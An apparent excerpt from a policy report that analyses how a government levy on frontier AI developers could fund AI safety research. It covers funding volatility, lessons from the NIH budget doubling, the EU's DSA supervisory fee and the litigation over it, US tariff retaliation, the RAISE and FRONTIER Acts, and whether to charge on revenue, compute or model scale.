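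A commenter on the post disagreed and named five existing organisations that could each use another $10 million. This is a good argument for a small levy, because those five grants would use half of a $100 million budget, but it does not show that a fund could spend $900 million as easily. A Coefficient Giving staff member replied that some organisations were looking for other funders so that they would depend less on Coefficient Giving, and that money from elsewhere was scarcer. A levy could therefore be useful as a second source of income even when total funding was plentiful.

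Larger and faster grants would reduce the need for staff. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to a single new organisation, Resolution, and approved $10 million for another project 12 days after the first conversation. A public fund would probably move more slowly, because it would have to publish its criteria, manage conflicts of interest and justify its decisions.

*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a 2026 forum post by PierreChuzeville, models a scenario in which donors want to give $6.84 billion in 2028 but the field can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion. The field doesn't catch up until 2033. The spending limits are assumptions and already look too low, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $0.92 billion this year. The comparison is imperfect because grants can last several years and the model uses a narrow definition of AI safety.

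All the new donations in the model's main scenario come from the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. If that is roughly right, a rate-first levy would raise the most money when donations were also highest, and both could fall together if the companies did badly. A budget-first levy would not add to these swings.

### What happened when medical research money doubled

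Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, from $13.7 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. Over the next five years the budget grew by about 2% a year. Research costs rose faster, so by 2008 the budget paid for roughly a tenth less research than in 2003.

Universities had used the boom to build laboratories and hire scientists, many of whom depended on future grants for their salaries. Applications for research grants nearly doubled between 1998 and 2006. The share that succeeded fell from almost a third to about a fifth, even though the budget was still far larger than before the boom.

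Multi-year grants make a sudden stop worse. Suppose the levy fund spends all its income each year on four-year grants, paid in equal yearly instalments. Its income triples twice and then stays level:

| Year | Income | Owed on earlier grants | Left for new grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| 2 | $300 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| 3 | $900 million | $300 million | $600 million |
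| 4 | $900 million | $900 million | $0 |
| 5 | $900 million | $800 million | $100 million |

In year 4 the fund has as much money as ever but cannot make any new awards. Researchers who trained during the boom would be looking for their first grants just as new awards stopped.

The NIH had many other commitments and never reached this point. Its budget also grew by only about 15% a year, and it had long experience of choosing projects, so a new AI fund whose income tripled each year could have a harder time. However, AI safety can recruit from the much larger pool of people who already work in machine learning and related subjects, and they may need less training than a new medical scientist. The $10 million grant that Coefficient Giving approved so quickly was for an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

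The doubling also paid for a great deal of useful research, so rapid growth is not always wasteful. Most of the difficulties came when the growth stopped after laboratories had already planned for more.

### Which safeguards would work?

The fund could avoid the year-4 problem by setting aside the full cost of each grant when it awards it. It would then support fewer projects at first, but all $900 million of its year-4 income would be available for new ones. Existing projects would also keep their funding if a payer left.

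Charging the levy on average revenue over several years would do little to steady the fund's income while revenue is growing fast. If revenue has been tripling every year, a three-year average is about 48% of the latest year's figure, so the levy raises less money, but its income still triples every year. Averaging is more useful when growth stops, because it gives researchers more time to adjust. If revenue levelled off at $900 billion in year 3, a 0.1% levy would raise about $433 million that year, $700 million the next and $900 million the year after. But a company in sudden decline would owe money on sales from better years just when it could least afford to pay.

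A reserve is better protection against losing a payer. In the earlier example, losing the $40 million contribution left the fund $15 million short. A reserve of $15 million would cover existing grants if the fund made no new awards for a year. With $80 million in reserve, the fund could continue as normal for two years while lawmakers decided whether to change the levy.

The fund could build a reserve by capping the growth of its spending. With a limit of 50% a year, it would spend $100 million, $150 million and $225 million over three years. If income also started at $100 million but tripled each year, the fund would have $825 million left over, far more than it needed. Lawmakers might then be tempted to divert the money, as several US states have done with phone charges meant for 911 emergency services. It would be safer to reduce the levy automatically once the reserve covered about two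 years of spending.

The fund could invest its surplus in a permanent endowment. Spending 5% a year of the $1.3 billion that the rate-first levy raises over three years could provide $65 million annually. An endowment would reduce the payers' bargaining power more than any other safeguard, because they could not withhold money that the fund already had. But most of the money would still be unspent after ten years, when the danger arrives in Jones's model. Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and expand. Spending the endowment over ten years would be a reasonable compromise and would provide at least $130 million a year if the investments did not lose money.

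The fund should also avoid investing in AI companies and their suppliers, because it could then lose savings and levy income at the same time. On the Friday when news of OpenAI's slowdown spread, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 8% and those in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. Forlini notes that a Senate hearing involving Nvidia's chief executive had also unsettled investors.

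Either type of levy would need scheduled reviews. If revenue tripled every year, it would grow 27-fold between reviews three years apart, so a fixed rate could quickly become far too high. A budget-first levy with planned increases would be easier to manage. Its total could rise from $100 million to $150 million and then $225 million, and reviewers could then set the next three years' budgets based on how well researchers had used the money. If revenue tripled each year, the effective rate would still fall to 0.025% by the third year, but no large surplus would build up.

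Each review would also give the largest payers a chance to lobby for a smaller levy. Their position would be even stronger if the levy expired unless lawmakers renewed it, as the PCORI fee does, because they could end it just by delaying a decision. It would be safer for the levy to continue at its existing total until lawmakers agreed on a new one.

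## Can one country charge developers that operate worldwide?

A research fund also needs a government that can make the developers pay. Any country can charge companies for business they do with its residents, and the EU already charges large online platforms according to their number of EU users. Most frontier developers are based in the United States, which could charge them on their worldwide revenue. Other governments can charge them only for business with their own residents, at some risk of US retaliation.

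### Where is an AI model?

Cattle, gas pipelines and insured patients are easy to locate, but AI is much harder. Suppose a Californian company trains a model in a Norwegian data centre and bills its European customers through an Irish subsidiary. A German firm builds the model into an app and sells it in Brazil, where someone uses it to attack a hospital in Kenya. All six countries have some connection with the model, but a levy must be based on a connection that officials can measure before any harm occurs. It can't be based on where the harm occurs, because a disaster that the research is meant to prevent could happen anywhere.

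A state could charge for training on its territory. Large training runs are hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that the largest run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. But a company that trained its models abroad would owe nothing, however much it sold in the country. If a company split a run between data centres in two countries, both countries might charge for the whole model.

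Charging companies with headquarters in the country avoids this problem, because the levy can cover their worldwide business. But foreign developers would not pay, even if they dominate the local market. It can also be unclear where a developer is based. Google DeepMind is based in London and its parent company, Alphabet, is in California, so Britain and the United States could each claim the right to charge it.

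A levy on local sales would treat foreign and domestic developers alike, just as the beef checkoff charges importers as well as domestic producers. Officials would need a rule for where a sale takes place. If an app maker in Germany pays for a model that people in Brazil use through the app, Germany could charge the levy because the buyer is there, and Brazil could charge it because the users are there. The developer's home country might also charge the same revenue if its levy covers worldwide revenue. Developers that give their models away would pay nothing.

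A charge based on use would cover free services, but it depends on the companies' own user counts. A law can also combine several of these connections, as New York's RAISE Act does by covering models developed, deployed or operating in the state. This leaves fewer gaps but makes double charging more likely.

Open-weight models are the largest gap. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model and run it. If a Chinese company trains one at home and a million people in France run it on their own computers, France has no training, headquarters or sales to charge. It could charge cloud companies that host the model, but they did not create it and may not know what their customers are running. The fund would lose some income but could still study the model, because researchers can inspect an open-weight model without asking its developer.

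### What the EU's platform fee shows

The closest working example is the supervisory fee under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, face extra duties and pay for the European Commission to supervise them. *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, counts 28 such services after the latest additions in August 2026.

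This is a cost-recovery fee, and very little of it pays for research. The Commission spent €42.6 million from the fee in 2025, half of it on staff. The EU's centre for studying algorithms received €1 million for supporting investigations and enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). But the method of charging could work for a research levy.

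The fee is budget-first. The Commission estimates next year's costs, C, and divides them among the services. Before any adjustment, service i owes:

fee = C × (Uᵢ × Tᵢ) / (sum of U × T for all services)

U depends on the service's average monthly users in the EU, and T is the share of the year for which the rules apply to the service. If the Commission overestimates its costs, it deducts the surplus from a later year's total. In 2025, for example, it spent €15.7 million less than forecast, and it will take this into account when it estimates costs for 2027.

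The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) also limits each company's fee to 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous year. If the company belongs to a group with combined accounts, the whole group's profit counts. The other companies cover any shortfall in proportion to their users, until they reach their own limits.

Suppose three services with 50 million, 100 million and 150 million users share a €12 million bill. They would normally pay €2 million, €4 million and €6 million. If the largest makes a loss, its limit is zero, so the other two pay €4 million and €8 million. The company paying €8 million would need a worldwide profit of at least €16 billion to stay within its own limit. CCIA (2023), a trade association for technology companies, objected to this rule while the Commission was drafting it, arguing that services should not have to cover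 amounts that others were excused from paying.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI's new duties start in January 2027. Under the rule, OpenAI would owe a fee for 2027 only if it made a profit in 2026, which looks very unlikely given its recent losses. If it made no profit, profitable platforms would pay for the supervision of ChatGPT.

A research levy with the same limit would exempt some of the main companies it was meant to charge. Raising $100 million would require payers with combined profits of at least $200 billion. Alphabet and Meta might pay most of it while OpenAI and Anthropic pay nothing. A limit based on revenue would better suit fast-growing companies, which can have plenty of cash from investors without making a profit.

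User counts are also a poor basis for a levy on AI developers. ChatGPT's official figure of 159.1 million covers only EU users of its search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that many people use ChatGPT to chat without searching the web. A bank might also process millions of documents with a model and add hardly any users to the count.

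### The court cases over the fee

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, ruled for them on 10 September 2025. Companies had counted their users in different ways, and some kept their methods confidential. The Commission therefore estimated the numbers itself, using data from the outside firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and set out its method in an annex to each company's bill.

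In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could use one method to count every company's users. But because the user count determines the fee, the Commission should have set out the method in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and national governments can block, rather than in the individual decisions. The court did not decide TikTok's complaints about the profit limit or about making other companies cover shortfalls.

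TikTok did not get its money back straight away. The court found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay and worried that immediate refunds would leave the Commission unable to do its work. It therefore kept the annulled decision in effect until the Commission could correct the problem, for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final.

The judgment is not yet final. The Commission appealed in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*, and TikTok's case is also under appeal. No new method appears to have replaced the annulled one. The 2023 regulation was still in force in July 2026, and the 12-month deadline cannot start until the appeals end.

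Meanwhile the disputes have multiplied, with eleven cases open at the end of March 2026: two about the fees for 2023, three about 2024 and six about 2025. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the newest ones challenge the use of group-wide profits and how the Commission counts users. The fees are small for companies of this size. Meta expected to pay about €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

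Even so, every company paid its 2025 fee on time, and the Commission collected €54.8 million. So a government can collect a charge from a few global technology companies even while they sue over it. The EU can send the bills to subsidiaries within its borders, such as TikTok's in Dublin. Lawmakers designing a research levy could avoid the 2025 defeat by writing the measurement method into the law itself. They should also require companies to pay while a case continues. The fund would still need a reserve in case it lost in court.

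### Retaliation against digital taxes

A levy on AI sales might look like a digital services tax, which charges large technology companies on revenue from a country's users. US governments have treated such taxes as discriminatory because many of those companies are American.

On 27 June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% digital services tax. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax. The revenue was worth less to Canada than its trade with the United States.

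In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on US companies. He said the tariff would override existing trade deals, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) reported that the threat came a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, but that the EU would not back down.

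More than a dozen countries already had such taxes. Trump's post was mainly about European countries preparing new ones, and he said the tariff would follow "if they proceed". A new levy could therefore be riskier than an existing tax. It is unclear whether the threat still stands in December 2026, or whether any country has faced the tariff.

The president's legal power to carry out the tariff threat is also uncertain. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the country-by-country tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. He replaced them with a 10% global tariff under a law that limits such tariffs to 150 days. Another trade law allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign taxes, but only after an investigation, which would give the other country time to negotiate. Still, the threat alone was enough to change Canada's policy.

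Even a remote risk of US retaliation may outweigh the revenue from a small levy. Suppose frontier developers earn $5 billion a year in a country that exports $50 billion of goods a year to the United States. A 0.1% levy would raise $5 million a year. If the United States responded with a 100% tariff that halved those exports, the country's companies would lose $25 billion in annual sales. A one-in-5,000 chance of such a tariff would mean an expected loss of $5 million in sales, as much as the levy would raise. The companies would lose less in profit than in sales, but the country would still need to be very confident that the United States would not retaliate.

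A research levy would be easier to defend than a digital services tax. The rate could be far below 3%, the money would not go into the general budget, and American researchers could apply for grants. Charging companies from several countries would also help. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that nearly half of the companies under the EU's strictest platform rules are not American. The group of frontier developers charged would be less balanced, and the US government might not care how the levy differs from a digital services tax.

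### Would developers leave?

A 0.1% levy on revenue, or about $50 million a year for OpenAI, is unlikely to drive development abroad, although critics of AI taxes often warn of this. Companies choosing a site would have much larger costs to consider. For example, a 5-gigawatt data centre running at full power uses about 44 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a difference of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour in the price of electricity would change its annual bill by $44 million.

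Moving would also be expensive. If moving delayed OpenAI's next model and cost the company 1% of a year's revenue, the loss would be $500 million, or ten years of levy payments. Staff might refuse to go, and the new country would need enough power and a reliable supply of advanced chips. US export controls already restrict where companies can send those chips.

If a country bases the levy on local sales, a developer cannot reduce it by moving a data centre or headquarters. To avoid the levy, it would have to leave the market, giving up $1,000 of revenue for each dollar saved. It might still threaten to leave, or delay new products there, to discourage other countries from copying the levy.

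The objection is stronger for higher rates and for charges on computing. A 3% levy on revenue would cost OpenAI $1.5 billion a year, and a 1% levy on compute spending could cost it about $1.9 billion a year based on its present commitments. Existing data centres would probably stay where they are because moving them is expensive, but that expense would do little to stop OpenAI from building its next one in a country without the levy.

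Developers might also worry that a 0.1% levy would become a 3% levy once the government had a system for collecting it. A maximum rate in the law would help, although a later parliament could change it.

### A home-country levy, parallel levies or an international fund

The simplest option is for the United States to charge its own developers on worldwide revenue. One law would reach OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI wherever they trained or sold their models. Other countries would have little reason to retaliate, because the levy would fall on American companies. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate. But the procedure is for budget measures, so a requirement to give researchers access to models might need a separate law.

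American companies would be paying for research that also protected people elsewhere, but the United States could still gain much more than the research cost. If Americans received only a tenth of the public benefit in the earlier biological weapons example, they would gain $5 million from $1 million of research. The greater difficulty is political, since Congress would have to charge American companies while their Chinese competitors paid nothing.

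Other countries might not want to wait for Congress, or to leave all the decisions about research to an American fund. They could charge local sales themselves, and the home country could give developers credit for what they paid abroad. Suppose an American developer earns $30 billion at home and $20 billion abroad, and every country charges 0.1%:

| Arrangement | Developer pays | US fund receives | Foreign funds receive | International fund receives |
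|---|---|---|---|---|
| US levy on worldwide revenue | $50 million | $50 million | $0 | $0 |
| US and foreign levies without credits | $70 million | $50 million | $20 million | $0 |
| US and foreign levies with credits | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million | $0 |
| One international levy | $50 million | $0 | $0 | $50 million |

With credits, foreign levies cost the developer nothing extra, so it has less reason to oppose them. The US government has more reason to oppose them, because its fund loses $20 million. It could protect the research by giving credit only for levies that fund safety studies with published results. Without that condition, other countries could take a share of the money and spend it on something else.

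Credits work only if the home country has a levy. Without one, countries that charge local sales could still avoid charging the same revenue twice by agreeing on where a sale takes place. The simplest rule would probably be to use the paying customer's location, with cloud companies reporting the sales they make for developers. In the earlier example, Germany, not Brazil, would charge for the app maker's use of the model.

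Separate funds would also have to compete for the few people who know how to choose AI safety projects. A country raising $5 million a year might do better to contribute to another country's fund than to start its own.

An international fund would avoid this duplication and could give smaller countries a say in what it paid for. Governments would have to agree on a rate, a method of measurement and a way to choose projects. They would also need a reason to join, because they could use the published research without contributing.

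Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would promote research and check that countries regulated frontier AI properly. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips, which would give them a reason to comply. The threat to withhold chips could be powerful because a few companies control many stages of chip production. Governments could add a research levy to the agency's standards, although Belfield does not propose this.

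But the United States and its allies would have to agree to use their control of chips in this way. The threat would also weaken if China could make enough advanced chips itself, or if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of computing power. Belfield expects building such institutions to take years or decades.

A US levy could start much sooner and raise most of the available money. If Congress will not pass one, the EU is in the best position to act, because it has a large market and already collects a similar charge. Smaller countries would be safer joining the EU than acting alone, because the United States would find it harder to single them out.

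## Should the levy be charged on revenue, compute or model scale?

Any government that sets up a levy must decide which companies pay and, separately, how to divide the bill among them. Proposals often combine the two decisions. Training compute is a good way to decide which companies should pay. Revenue is a better way to divide the bill, because companies already record it and it roughly tracks what they can afford.

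### Thresholds and bases

A threshold determines who pays, and the levy base determines how much. Both can be based on the same quantity, as in the EU's platform fee, which uses user numbers to select the platforms and to split the cost. A law could also select developers by their training compute and charge them on their revenue.

A rough measure can work well as a threshold for deciding who pays a levy but badly as the base for calculating how much they owe. Suppose a developer uses ten times the training compute that the law sets as its threshold. If officials underestimate the developer's compute by half, they still put it at five times the threshold, and it still has to pay. If the levy were charged on compute, the same mistake would halve the developer's bill.

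Thresholds cause the most trouble for companies close to them. Suppose a law charges 0.2% on all the revenue of any developer that earns more than $500 million. A company with exactly $500 million owes nothing, but one more dollar of sales would cost it $1 million. It would have a reason to delay a sale or move part of its business into another company. Charging the levy only on revenue above $500 million removes the jump, because the bill then rises gradually from zero.

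Faivre and Cen call size thresholds for AI "brittle". Developers can restructure or make small design changes to stay just below a threshold, and the threshold soon goes out of date. Counting a company together with its affiliates prevents the simplest kind of restructuring, and lawmakers in New York and Washington have done this.

### What New York and Congress have written so far

From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to cover the cost of administering the law. A developer qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a developer cannot legally develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying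 its share.

The Act requires developers to pay "in pro rata shares" but does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. They could be based on worldwide revenue, revenue in New York, training compute or the number of frontier models. The $500 million threshold helps determine which developers pay, but not how much each one owes.

New York's Department of Financial Services could decide by regulation how to divide the charge among companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rule-making power as broad. The department's new AI office has already opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The choice matters even for a modest charge. If the shares followed total revenue, a company that earned most of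 its money from advertising or online shopping could pay nearly all the costs of supervising AI.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, adds a third kind of threshold, spending on AI development. It has two tiers for bigger companies, and a developer must meet every threshold for a tier to be placed in it.

| Category | Training compute | Group revenue | AI development spending |
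|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, large developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in the previous year | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $50 million over three years | At least $1 billion over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $5 billion over three years | At least $10 billion over three years |

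The spending test brings in companies that invest heavily but sell little. A developer with sales of $20 million a year would be far too small for New York's charge, but it would count as large under the federal bill if it had spent $1 billion. Neither measure would cover a developer with no sales, even if it had spent $20 billion.

The FRONTIER Act's registration fee would do very little for research because it has to cover only the cost of running a register of large developers. The bill contains no formula for dividing that cost among them. The penalty for not paying is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That may be enough to enforce a small fee, but a research levy would need a larger penalty because a developer could owe tens of millions of dollars.

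The bill could also weaken New York's charge. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*. The summary gives the RAISE Act as an example of the laws the bill is aimed at. New York might then have little reason to charge developers because it would have little left to administer.

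An earlier, more generous federal draft would have given legal standing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI systems and develops guidelines. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes an authorised budget of $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. CAISI could also have collected fees from large frontier developers and the organisations licensed to check them.

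Some of that money could have paid for work close to safety research, because CAISI's tasks would have included guidelines on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. But the fees would have covered a government agency's costs, with nothing set aside for independent researchers. The summary gives no formula for the fees, so lawmakers designing a research levy would have to choose their own base.

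### Three ways to split $100 million

Suppose three developers must pay $100 million between them. Developer A has revenue of $40 billion and uses 50% of the group's compute. B has $9 billion and 40%, and C has $1 billion and 10%. The percentages in brackets show each bill as a share of the company's revenue.

| Developer | Charge on revenue | Charge on compute | Flat charge per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
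| A | $80 million (0.2%) | $50 million (0.13%) | $33.3 million (0.08%) |
| B | $18 million (0.2%) | $40 million (0.44%) | $33.3 million (0.37%) |
| C | $2 million (0.2%) | $10 million (1%) | $33.3 million (3.3%) |

Charging the levy on compute instead of revenue saves A $30 million, more than doubles B's bill and makes C's five times as high. B and C use a lot of compute relative to their sales, as a company might while still developing its products.

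The flat charge is the easiest to administer, because officials only have to count the payers. But C would pay a share of its revenue 40 times as large as A's. Each bill would also depend on how many other companies qualified. If a fourth developer crossed the threshold, everyone's bill would fall to $25 million. If B and C merged, A's bill would rise to $50 million.

Revenue, compute and model scale don't measure danger directly, but some may track risk more closely than others. The choice of what to charge can also give companies good or bad incentives. Officials must be able to measure whatever is charged, and it must be hard for companies to avoid.

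### Revenue

Companies already calculate revenue for their investors, lenders and tax returns, so a levy on revenue requires little new measurement. Unlike a charge on profit, it also reaches developers that make losses. Taxable profit can be a poor measure even for profitable companies. Ramzanali puts the federal tax breaks of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia at $75 billion in 2025, and cites effective tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet and 3.6% for Meta, compared with the standard 21%.

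Sales through partners are a more serious problem. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer could report revenue of $100 or $80. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Axios reported in October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the $70 billion figure included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts them.

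A fixed rate of 0.1% would raise $70 million from OpenAI on the higher count of its revenue and $50 million on the lower one. Under a budget-first levy, the choice of count would also affect OpenAI's rivals. If OpenAI and Anthropic split a $100 million bill in proportion to revenue, and Anthropic's revenue was $81 billion, OpenAI would owe about $46 million on the higher count and $38 million on the lower one. Anthropic would pay the rest, so its bill would change by about $8 million depending on how OpenAI's revenue was counted.

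The law should therefore set one method for everyone. The price the customer pays is probably the best basis, because it does not depend on the terms of a private contract and officials can check it against the cloud company's records. If the cloud company is also a frontier developer, it should leave these resales out of its own total so that the levy is not charged twice on the same sale.

A revenue levy is harder to apply to conglomerates. Suppose A belongs to a group that earns $400 billion a year, including A's $40 billion from AI. If the levy applied to the whole group's revenue, A would pay $97.6 million of the $100 million, mostly because of products unrelated to AI. If it applied only to AI revenue, the group could classify $30 billion of its AI sales as something else and cut A's bill from $80 million to $50 million. B's bill would then rise from $18 million to $45 million, and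 C's from $2 million to $5 million.

B and C would at least have a reason to challenge A's figures. With a fixed rate of 0.2%, the same trick would save A $60 million at the fund's expense and cost B and C nothing.

Some sales are hard to classify. A search company may show advertisements beside AI-written answers, and an office software company may add an AI assistant and raise the price of the whole package. Faivre and Cen discuss requiring corporate groups to put their AI business in a separate subsidiary. The rest of the group would then have to pay the subsidiary for using its models, and officials would need to check that the price was realistic. Tax authorities already do this when companies in the same group trade with each other across borders.

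Faivre and Cen also suggest relying on what companies tell their customers, so that a company that advertised a product as AI would have to treat it as AI for tax purposes. This would discourage exaggerated marketing, but it could bring in many products with only trivial AI features. The rule would work better for a levy with a threshold that already limited payers to frontier developers.

A levy on revenue would also raise nothing from models that a developer has not released. A company might use its most capable model to write code or design the next model long before customers can buy it. Both the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act treat such internal use as a possible source of catastrophic risk, and require large developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

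A 0.2% levy on revenue would add only 20 cents to the cost of a $100 sale, so it would have almost no effect on behaviour. That is a weakness if the aim is to discourage dangerous projects, but an advantage if the aim is to pay for research, because companies would have little reason to rearrange their business to avoid the charge.

### Development spending

A levy on what developers spend would cover unreleased models. A company that spent $5 billion on a model would owe money even if it never sold access to it. Lawmakers could borrow the FRONTIER Act's definition of spending, which includes money spent on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it.

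The definition works better as a threshold than as a base. It counts spending on security and evaluation, which includes some of the safety work that the public wants developers to do. If the three developers spent $40 billion between them, a levy of 0.25% would raise $100 million, and a developer that spent an extra $1 billion on security would owe another $2.5 million. That is a small amount, but it would still be a charge for protecting models. Lawmakers could exempt this spending, but developers would then try to classify ordinary engineering as security work.

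The amount owed would also depend on whether a developer owns or rents its computing power. A renter's price includes the cloud provider's profit margin, while an owner pays only its own costs, so two companies could train identical models and report quite different spending. Spending could also jump in a single year, because a developer might buy several years' worth of chips at once. The bill's three-year period would smooth out some of these jumps, but chips that serve both research and customers would still need a rule for splitting their cost.

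### Compute

A levy on compute would differ greatly depending on whether it applied to the chips that companies buy, the operations they use for training, or the tokens that their models read and write.

Chips are the easiest to count, because a few companies make most of the advanced ones. But the buyer is often a cloud company that rents them to thousands of customers, including drug companies, weather forecasters and universities. Safety researchers need chips too, so the levy would take money from the people it is meant to fund. It would also miss the chips that developers already own. The GPU tax Jones suggests may make sense as a broad tax on AI, but it would be a clumsy way to charge a handful of frontier developers.

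A charge on rented computing has the opposite problem. If A owned its data centres while B and C rented theirs, a levy only on purchases of cloud computing would charge A nothing, B $80 million and C $20 million. Faivre and Cen point out that companies could avoid such a charge by building their own data centres, and that charging for internal use as well would fix this. The levy would then have to measure the amount of computing used, because companies don't bill themselves for internal use.

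Measuring the compute used in a training run takes some estimation. A modern chip might be capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second but average only 40% of that in practice. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take 50,000 chips about two months. If officials assumed 50% when the true figure was 30%, their estimate of the operations would be two thirds too high. An error of that size would rarely change which companies were above the threshold, but if the levy were a flat rate per operation, it would make a company's bill two thirds too high as well.

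Suppose the three developers use 10²⁸ training operations a year in total. To raise $100 million, the levy would have to charge $1 million for every 10²⁶ operations. If B then finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute, its bill falls from $40 million to $25 million. Because the levy still has to raise $100 million, A's bill rises from $50 million to $62.5 million and C's from $10 million to $12.5 million, even though neither has changed anything. The levy has rewarded B for efficiency, though its model may be just as dangerous as before.

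Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make a similar argument about the compute used to run models. If an improvement halves the operations needed to code a website, a tax on operations also halves, although the customer gets the same website. They prefer to tax tokens, because the number of tokens in the answer stays the same.

Tokens are also hard to measure. Different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count depends on the language. Some models write long chains of reasoning that the customer never sees. Only the developer can observe the whole process, so it could report a smaller number to the tax office than to the customer.

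Irwin and colleagues propose three levels of checking. Cloud companies would first compare the developer's token count with their own records. If this failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the developer's systems. The first two methods do not yet work reliably, as the paper acknowledges, so inspections would be necessary for now. The paper's "high" score for the ease of auditing token taxes therefore seems optimistic. If a company runs its models in its own data centres, there may also be no outside firm with records to compare.

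A research levy may not need to count tokens. Irwin and colleagues would collect their tax as a percentage of the customer's bill, so a 10% tax on $1 of tokens would be 10 cents. This is a charge on revenue, and the number of tokens matters only because it helps determine the bill. A levy with a fixed price per token would need an accurate count, and it would charge the same per token for a cheap model that sorts emails as for an expensive one that designs molecules.

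They would also exempt businesses that use AI to produce something else, and charge only the final customer. This exemption has advantages in a general tax, but it would be strange in a levy meant to deal with catastrophic risk, because someone could misuse a company's account as easily as a personal one.

### Model scale

Larger models are generally more capable, so a levy based on scale would fall mainly on the systems that most worry safety researchers. It would also cover models that a developer had not released. Scale is usually measured by the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns during training, or by the number of training operations.

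They are related by a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training operations are a better basis for the levy than parameter count. A model with 500 billion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 33 trillion tokens, and a model half the size would reach the same total after training on twice as much text. A charge on parameters would halve the second developer's levy even though both used the same amount of compute. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes the total parameter count an even poorer guide to what they can do.

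But developers can make a model more capable without a large training run. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's answers and can acquire many of its skills at much lower cost. If A spent 5 × 10²⁶ operations on a large model and distilled it into a small one, A would still be over the threshold and pay the levy. A rival that trained its own small model on the large model's answers might use only 10²⁵ operations and owe nothing. The definitions of a frontier model in the RAISE and FRONTIER Acts do not mention distillation.

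A charge on training compute would also miss the compute used to run a model after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it has longer to reason, makes several attempts or works alongside many copies of itself. This costs the developer more each time someone uses the model but adds nothing to the training total, so the charge would encourage developers to shift spending towards this kind of use. Both definitions do include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which closes a large loophole, since developers now do a lot of training after the original run.

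Developers could also split models to stay below the threshold. Instead of training one general model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer could train three specialised ones with 0.9 × 10²⁶ each, giving up only a tenth of the compute. This is unlikely if customers strongly prefer a single general model, and no company would redesign its main product to save a few million dollars. But a smaller developer facing a flat charge of $33.3 million might well consider it.

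Any fixed compute threshold will also become less accurate over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, including some whose models are well behind the best. As training methods improve, dangerous abilities may appear in models trained with fewer operations. Officials would need to raise the threshold in the first case and lower it in the second. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years but would let officials only raise the threshold.

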